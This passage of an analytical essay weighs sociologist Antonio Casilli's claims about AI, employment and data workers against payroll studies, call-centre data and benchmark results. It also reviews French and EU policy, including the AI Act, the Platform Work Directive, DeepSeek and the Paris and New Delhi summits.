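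The result for young workers supports Casilli's argument less well. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This leaves employment in the exposed group 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

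Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But they do answer an objection that Casilli relayed from Christian Gärtner, a professor in Munich, who suspected that companies had simply hired too many people after the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and they have since fallen well below it.

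One point in favor of Casilli's freelancer hypothesis is that a payroll database leaves out freelancers. But by his own account, companies have been turning employees into contractors for more than a decade, and it is not clear why this should suddenly affect the young and not their older colleagues in the same occupations. The gap also comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving. If companies were dismissing employees and rehiring them as contractors, departures should have risen. Casilli could reply that companies now take on beginners as freelancers from the start. Tax records on self-employed people in their early twenties would show whether he is right.

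The study also allows a rough check on his argument about discipline. If fear of replacement made workers accept less, pay in the exposed occupations would probably fall behind. The economists found a change in the number of jobs but not in base pay. Fear may still lead workers to work longer hours or complain less, which payroll data would mostly miss.

Call centres are a better test of whether work is only moving, because companies have been sending call centre work abroad for decades. En-Contact's *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* (2025) names Amazon, the telephone company SFR and the broadcaster Canal+ among the firms that outsource customer service or data labelling to Madagascar. If companies were only replacing expensive staff with cheaper ones, the number of call centre jobs worldwide should stay about the same. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm,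 found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots.

A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is small, and the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. Revelio also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is closer to Casilli's prediction that people would still have work, but worse work. However, the call-centre jobs they left did not all move somewhere cheaper.

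### The demand for data workers

Casilli's other reason for thinking work will not run out is that AI depends on human labour. In his 2025 podcast interview with Arets, he said the number of data workers was still growing. He also said people were working more than ever and that global unemployment had not risen, despite a decade of forecasts that it would.

The kind of worker in demand may be changing. Journal du Net's *Comment les entreprises de l'IA organisent le chômage généralisé dans le monde* (2026) describes companies such as Outlier AI, Micro1 and Alignerr, which recruit experts to improve language models at specific tasks. In *Behind every algorithm*, Casilli accepts that AI companies have hired some specialists since ChatGPT, but calls them a small minority whom the companies show off to impress investors. Most data workers, he says, still do badly paid piecework. He knows these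 workers well, but he gives no figures for how the two groups have grown.

The experts are a more difficult case for Casilli. People who label photographs of salads are not usually canteen cashiers, but an accountant who corrects a model's accounts is training it to do accountancy, and Journal du Net raises the possibility that such experts are making themselves obsolete. Hiring them increases the demand for data work now, as Casilli would expect, but is meant to reduce the demand for accountants later. A growing number of data workers is therefore compatible with both his forecast and its opposite.

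Data work is not secure either. In May 2025, Casilli gave a lecture in Spain about the more than 2,000 content moderators in Barcelona who lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with their employer, Telus International. Casilli counts content moderators as data workers. Meta may have moved their work to other people or to software, but the end of the contract does not show which.

### False reasons and real capabilities

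People on both sides of this debate tend to confuse an employer's reasons for cutting jobs with the software's abilities. Casilli's evidence is mostly about employers' reasons. A subcontractor in Madagascar, good profits or a change of legal grounds can all show that a company was not honest about why it cut jobs, but they don't show what the software can do. Likewise, a model's excellent test results do not prove that a company dismissed anyone because of those results.

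A false claim that AI can replace staff may also become true later. If Onclusive's unions were right, and no program in September 2023 could sort and summarise the French press as well as the staff did, the company gave a false reason for the cuts. But language models have since improved at this kind of work. A company that cut those jobs too early, and paid cheaper workers to fill in, may now need neither group.

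The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly this can happen. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

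This is a problem for Casilli's hypothesis in particular. He thinks the missing young employees have become freelancers, and the index measures how well AI does freelance work. If he is right, many of them now compete with AI.

It is also a problem for the premise he gave Janselme in 2019, that AI could at most assist human decisions. That was fair for Siri, but not for a system that takes a client's brief and delivers finished work to a professional standard in two cases out of five. A person still has to write the brief, judge the result and deal with the other three cases, so this is not full automation. But one person can do that for many projects, and unless clients order far more of them, there will be less work for everyone else.

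Casilli can drop this premise and still forecast that AI will not replace workers, since he has other arguments, above all that AI will always need people to train and check it. But he can no longer treat each dishonest redundancy plan as evidence for that forecast. This matters because the payroll data in the Stanford study show that companies mostly hired fewer young Americans rather than laying them off. Unions could investigate the layoffs at Onclusive, but a company never has to give a reason for not hiring someone.

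## French and European AI strategy, 2023 to 2026

Casilli's policy proposals on AI mostly concern the people who prepare data for it, many of them far from France. He set them out in a *Libération* op-ed on 1 November 2023, *IA : trois mesures urgentes pour protéger les travailleurs de la donnée* ("three urgent measures to protect data workers"). His English summary, *Urgent Measures Needed to Protect Data Workers in the Age of AI* (2023), describes his co-signatories only as legal experts from the NGO Intérêt à Agir.

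The op-ed treats AI as one more product of globalisation. Companies in rich countries buy labour through long chains of subcontractors in poorer ones, and no legal system protects workers along the whole chain. Kenyans worked on ChatGPT, Colombian employees of the French company Teleperformance moderate TikTok, and Malagasy workers for subcontractors of Capgemini searched for undeclared swimming pools in France. The United Nations adopted principles for such supply chains in 2011, and the op-ed applies them to AI.

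It asks for three things:

- The EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, should make companies that produce, import or professionally use AI responsible for the social conditions in which people made it.
- Companies that profit from AI should look for abuses in their supply chains and reduce them.
- Victims should be able to go to court. French unions could already use the "duty of vigilance" law, which requires large companies to prevent serious abuses by their subcontractors.

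The AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not include the proposal. It treats annotation as a matter of data quality in high-risk systems and gives annotators no rights over pay or hours. The European supply-chain law that Casilli welcomed in his book came closer to the proposal, but in December 2025 the EU's negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion.

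The French law also applies only to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. It can apply to Teleperformance and Capgemini, but not to a start-up like AIView. A supermarket chain that buys AIView's theft detection may be big enough, though, and its duty under the law extends to its regular suppliers, so unions might do better to pursue the supermarket. The op-ed leaves out another method, which is to set labour standards in public contracts. The state could have done this for the swimming-pool project, which was carried out for the French tax authority.

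The op-ed's figure of "at least 150 million" data workers is much too high. It appears in the newspaper's introduction, which an editor may have written, but Casilli repeats it in his summary. The text of the op-ed says only that data workers are among the platform workers the World Bank had counted, and in a 2025 memo Casilli and his co-authors put the number of data workers at about 16 million. In August 2026, the American programme Democracy Now! again attributed to him an estimate of over 160 million people, in *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*. Sixteen million would be reason enough for a law, and its opponents can easily attack the larger number.

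### Digital sovereignty

*Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research data centre CASD, says that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne announced an AI Commission in September 2023 to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the commission. They gave President Macron 25 proposals on 13 March 2024.

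The case for a national industry was partly economic and partly about control. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024) warns of the "worrying weakness of France and Europe" and calls for innovation "to control our future". The worry about control is reasonable, since a country without its own AI companies has to accept the prices and conditions that foreign ones set. The commission's plan would cost €5 billion of public money a year for five years, according to the newsletter Dr AI. The commission also proposed a World AI Organization and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism for developing countries.

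Two weeks later, Casilli told *Le Nouvel Obs* that people bring up digital sovereignty when they want to avoid talking about companies' business models. The weekly's cover story was about whether screens, social networks and AI had made people more stupid, and he was answering a question about Macron's wish to "determine the proper use of screens for our children", not responding to the commission (Noyon (2024), in *Il faut défendre l’intelligence des usages*). Casilli replied that Macron was feeding a panic about platforms whose bosses he received at the Élysée. He said politicians in this position either talk about sovereignty, as though a practice were less serious when it happens at home, or hold citizens responsible.

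Casilli proposed breaking up the big platforms and making them pay their taxes. He called paying users for their data "idiotic" because it would turn them into poorly paid micro-workers. But breaking up Google might not help an annotator in Antananarivo much, because small French start-ups also buy cheap labour there.

Those start-ups are the best evidence that choosing a French supplier would not by itself improve working conditions. Arets also quotes Casilli as saying that French companies send data work to French-speaking Africa, much as companies in English-speaking countries send it to India. According to research on American and European firms summarised in *Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025), data workers earn a few cents a task on platforms and little more than a dollar an hour at outsourcing companies. French companies are also no more honest about who does the work. Casilli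 reminded *Le Nouvel Obs* that people had made a quarter of the calls by Duplex, Google's automated restaurant-booking assistant, and AIView's customers in France were no better informed about this kind of human work.

Still, a French supplier would be easier to regulate if it or its customers were large enough for the law to cover, a benefit of sovereignty that he overlooked in this interview. The legal tool he recommended in *Libération* depends on a company being established in France, so French unions can take Teleperformance to court over its Colombian moderators far more easily than they can take OpenAI to court over Kenyan workers.

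Casilli took a more balanced view in a February 2025 interview outside the French media. In *Don't believe the hype of DeepSeek & Open AI*, Tsimitakis (2025) asked him whether a European language model could keep Europe from becoming a "digital colony" of American companies. Casilli accepted that the worry about dependency was valid. He added that building models on the American or Chinese scale would take enormous amounts of money and labour, and that without structural changes Europe could repeat the exploitation it wanted to avoid.

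### The Platform Work Directive

European labour ministers approved the Platform Work Directive on 11 March 2024, after Estonia and Greece gave up their earlier abstentions. France had tried to correct the faults of platform work while keeping drivers and couriers self-employed. Dablanc (2024) wrote in *Travailleurs de plateforme* that France would now have to adapt to rules adopted against its wishes.

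On 22 March Casilli discussed the directive on France Culture's "Le Meilleur des mondes" with the union leader Brahim Ben Ali and the sociologist Sophie Bernard. The programme covered content moderators and data annotators as well as drivers and couriers. In his notice, Casilli leaves open whether the directive will give these workers sustainable conditions.

The directive, which the EU formally adopted in October 2024, covers employment status and management by software. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how their automated systems assign and assess work. They may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and a human must make any decision to close an account. Most of the rules on software also protect people who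 really are self-employed.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and it applies to platform work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. It covers a micro-worker in Lille who labels images for an American platform, but not someone in Madagascar doing the same work for that platform. The directive would not cover AIView's annotators even if their office moved to Marseille, unless their employer counted as a platform.

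The directive could still help many of the people Casilli studies. His group's 2024 survey of nine European countries found precarious conditions in data work, which women and migrants often do. But data workers may have trouble using the presumption of employment. A micro-worker who picks tasks from a list, a few minutes at a time and for many clients, will find it harder to show that the platform is in control than an Uber driver whose app sets the fare and the route.

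Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet of what it does for workers.

Casilli also wants people to recognize data workers' skills, which no directive can make them do. The day before the broadcast, *Libération* published an interview with him about these workers' career prospects. He presents it in *Read My Interview About AI and Global Inequalities* (2024), where he also appeals for people to stop calling the workers "unskilled". He is plainly right about the workers his team surveyed in Madagascar, who are mostly well educated.

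### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a chatbot that it said matched ChatGPT and cost only $5.6 million to train. Casilli responded on 5 February in a policy memo for the research group DiPLab, written with Le Bonniec and Posada. *The Human Cost of DeepSeek* (Casilli, Le Bonniec and Posada, 2025) attributes DeepSeek's performance to "a hidden workforce earning poverty wages" and compares the company to Theranos, the American blood-testing firm that collapsed when its technology turned out not to work.

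The memo has good evidence that China subsidises data annotation. The government aims for the sector to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027 and offers tax breaks to companies that set up in poorer cities. The memo also cites fieldwork by Julie Chen, who found workers paying to join fraudulent projects and clients refusing to pay for finished work. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, likewise reports that China's internet giants did not simply move this work abroad.

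The memo has little evidence about DeepSeek itself, and its conclusion is much more confident than that evidence allows. The company's papers credit 31 or 32 people as data annotators, and its founder reportedly labels data now and then. A technical report from January 2025 mentions data that people had filtered and enriched. Casilli and colleagues infer from this that the named annotators may be coordinating much larger teams in poorer cities. They concede that "nothing is certain" and that China is a "blind spot" in research on data work. The memo contains no interview, contract or payroll that connects DeepSeek to an annotation centre.

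The memo also misdescribes how DeepSeek trained its model. It says that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, still needs annotators to judge the outputs. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek assigned the rewards automatically, by checking whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests. Human judgement remained useful for tasks such as writing, where there is no answer to check, but the model was notable for its automatic rewards.

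Low wages cannot explain DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, because it doesn't include wages for annotators or engineers. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip hours of its underlying model's final training run by an assumed rental price. The memo also reports investigations that put the real cost near $500 million, about the same as OpenAI's. If that is correct, there is no large saving for cheap labour to explain.

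Casilli made a stronger point when he told Tsimitakis that the cost of people who check a model's outputs tends to be hidden in the accounts. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek's success came from annotators, and there are other possible explanations. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) studied more than 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that nearly all had studied or trained in China. It stresses their talent, which the memo treats as a façade for the workforce behind them.

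The memo's proposals are better than its diagnosis. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. DiPLab would extend these assessments to other systems and to the conditions of the people who label the data. It would have privacy regulators defend AI workers as well as consumers. Under such rules, DeepSeek would have to disclose how it annotates its data, and outsiders could find out whether there were 32 annotators or thousands.

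### The Paris and New Delhi summits

The memo came out five days before the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which Bouverot organised as Macron's special envoy. Neither the memo nor the interview with Tsimitakis, published the following week, mentions the summit. Casilli contributed to the French debate that month mainly through television, as editorial adviser on *Les sacrifiés de l'IA*, a documentary about workers in poorer countries. Lamoureux notes that France Télévisions made it available in February.

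At the summit, Macron announced another phase of the national AI strategy. According to France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), the first phase supported research from 2018 to 2022, and the next aimed to spread AI through the economy. Neither aim has much to do with the working conditions of the people who produce the data.

On 6 February 2025, Hiatus, a coalition of more than twenty organisations including the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, published an appeal in Le Monde against the mass deployment of AI, *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices*. The coalition wrote that AI intensifies the exploitation of workers, particularly in the global South, and that the AI Act really serves to promote a growing market. It considered Europe's race with the United States and China lost in advance, and demanded drastic limits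 on the use of AI. Casilli is not among the first signatories, though his research supports the appeal's claims about labour.

The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer usually agrees with these organisations, but thought the appeal was misdirected. In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, Bortzmeyer (2025) argues that AI is mostly a marketing term and that the appeal blames it for harms that other digital technology also causes. For example, French public services were getting worse as they moved online well before ChatGPT. He adds that critics who describe AI as a complete break with the past are repeating what its promoters say.

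This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Casilli's *Libération* op-ed, because it presents AI as another case of globalisation, but it does affect his remedies. If data workers in Madagascar are paid too little, so are call-centre staff there, who earn about the same, and a law on all subcontracting would help more people than a clause in the AI Act. Bortzmeyer's doubt that recent AI raises fundamentally new questions looks less justified at the end of 2026, when software can complete many paid freelance projects from start to finish.

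Casilli used much stronger language in a March 2025 interview with the French online outlet Blast. His summary, *Exposing Trump, Musk, and the Other Techno-Fascists* (2025), says that platform capitalism revives colonialism, racism and authoritarianism, and calls the result "techno-fascism in action". It cites click workers in Kenya and Colombia as evidence. Their treatment supports the charge of exploitation, and who works for whom gives some basis for the comparison with colonial trade. But their treatment is weak evidence of fascism, because by Casilli's own account companies with very different politics buy this labour, including French start-ups that have nothing to do with Trump or Musk.

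Casilli (2026) announced on 19 February that he had discussed who owns AI, along with data centres and data, on France 24's English-language channel as the AI summit in India was ending. France 24 is a French public broadcaster, but its English channel is aimed at viewers abroad.

French officials were by then using similar language. In Fondation France-Asie's *Reflections on the New Delhi AI Impact Summit*, Clara Chappaz, a former French minister for AI, described a few states and companies in a power struggle with the rest of the world. Macron warned countries against becoming mere data mines for foreign companies, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. Many of the foreign companies in Antananarivo are French.
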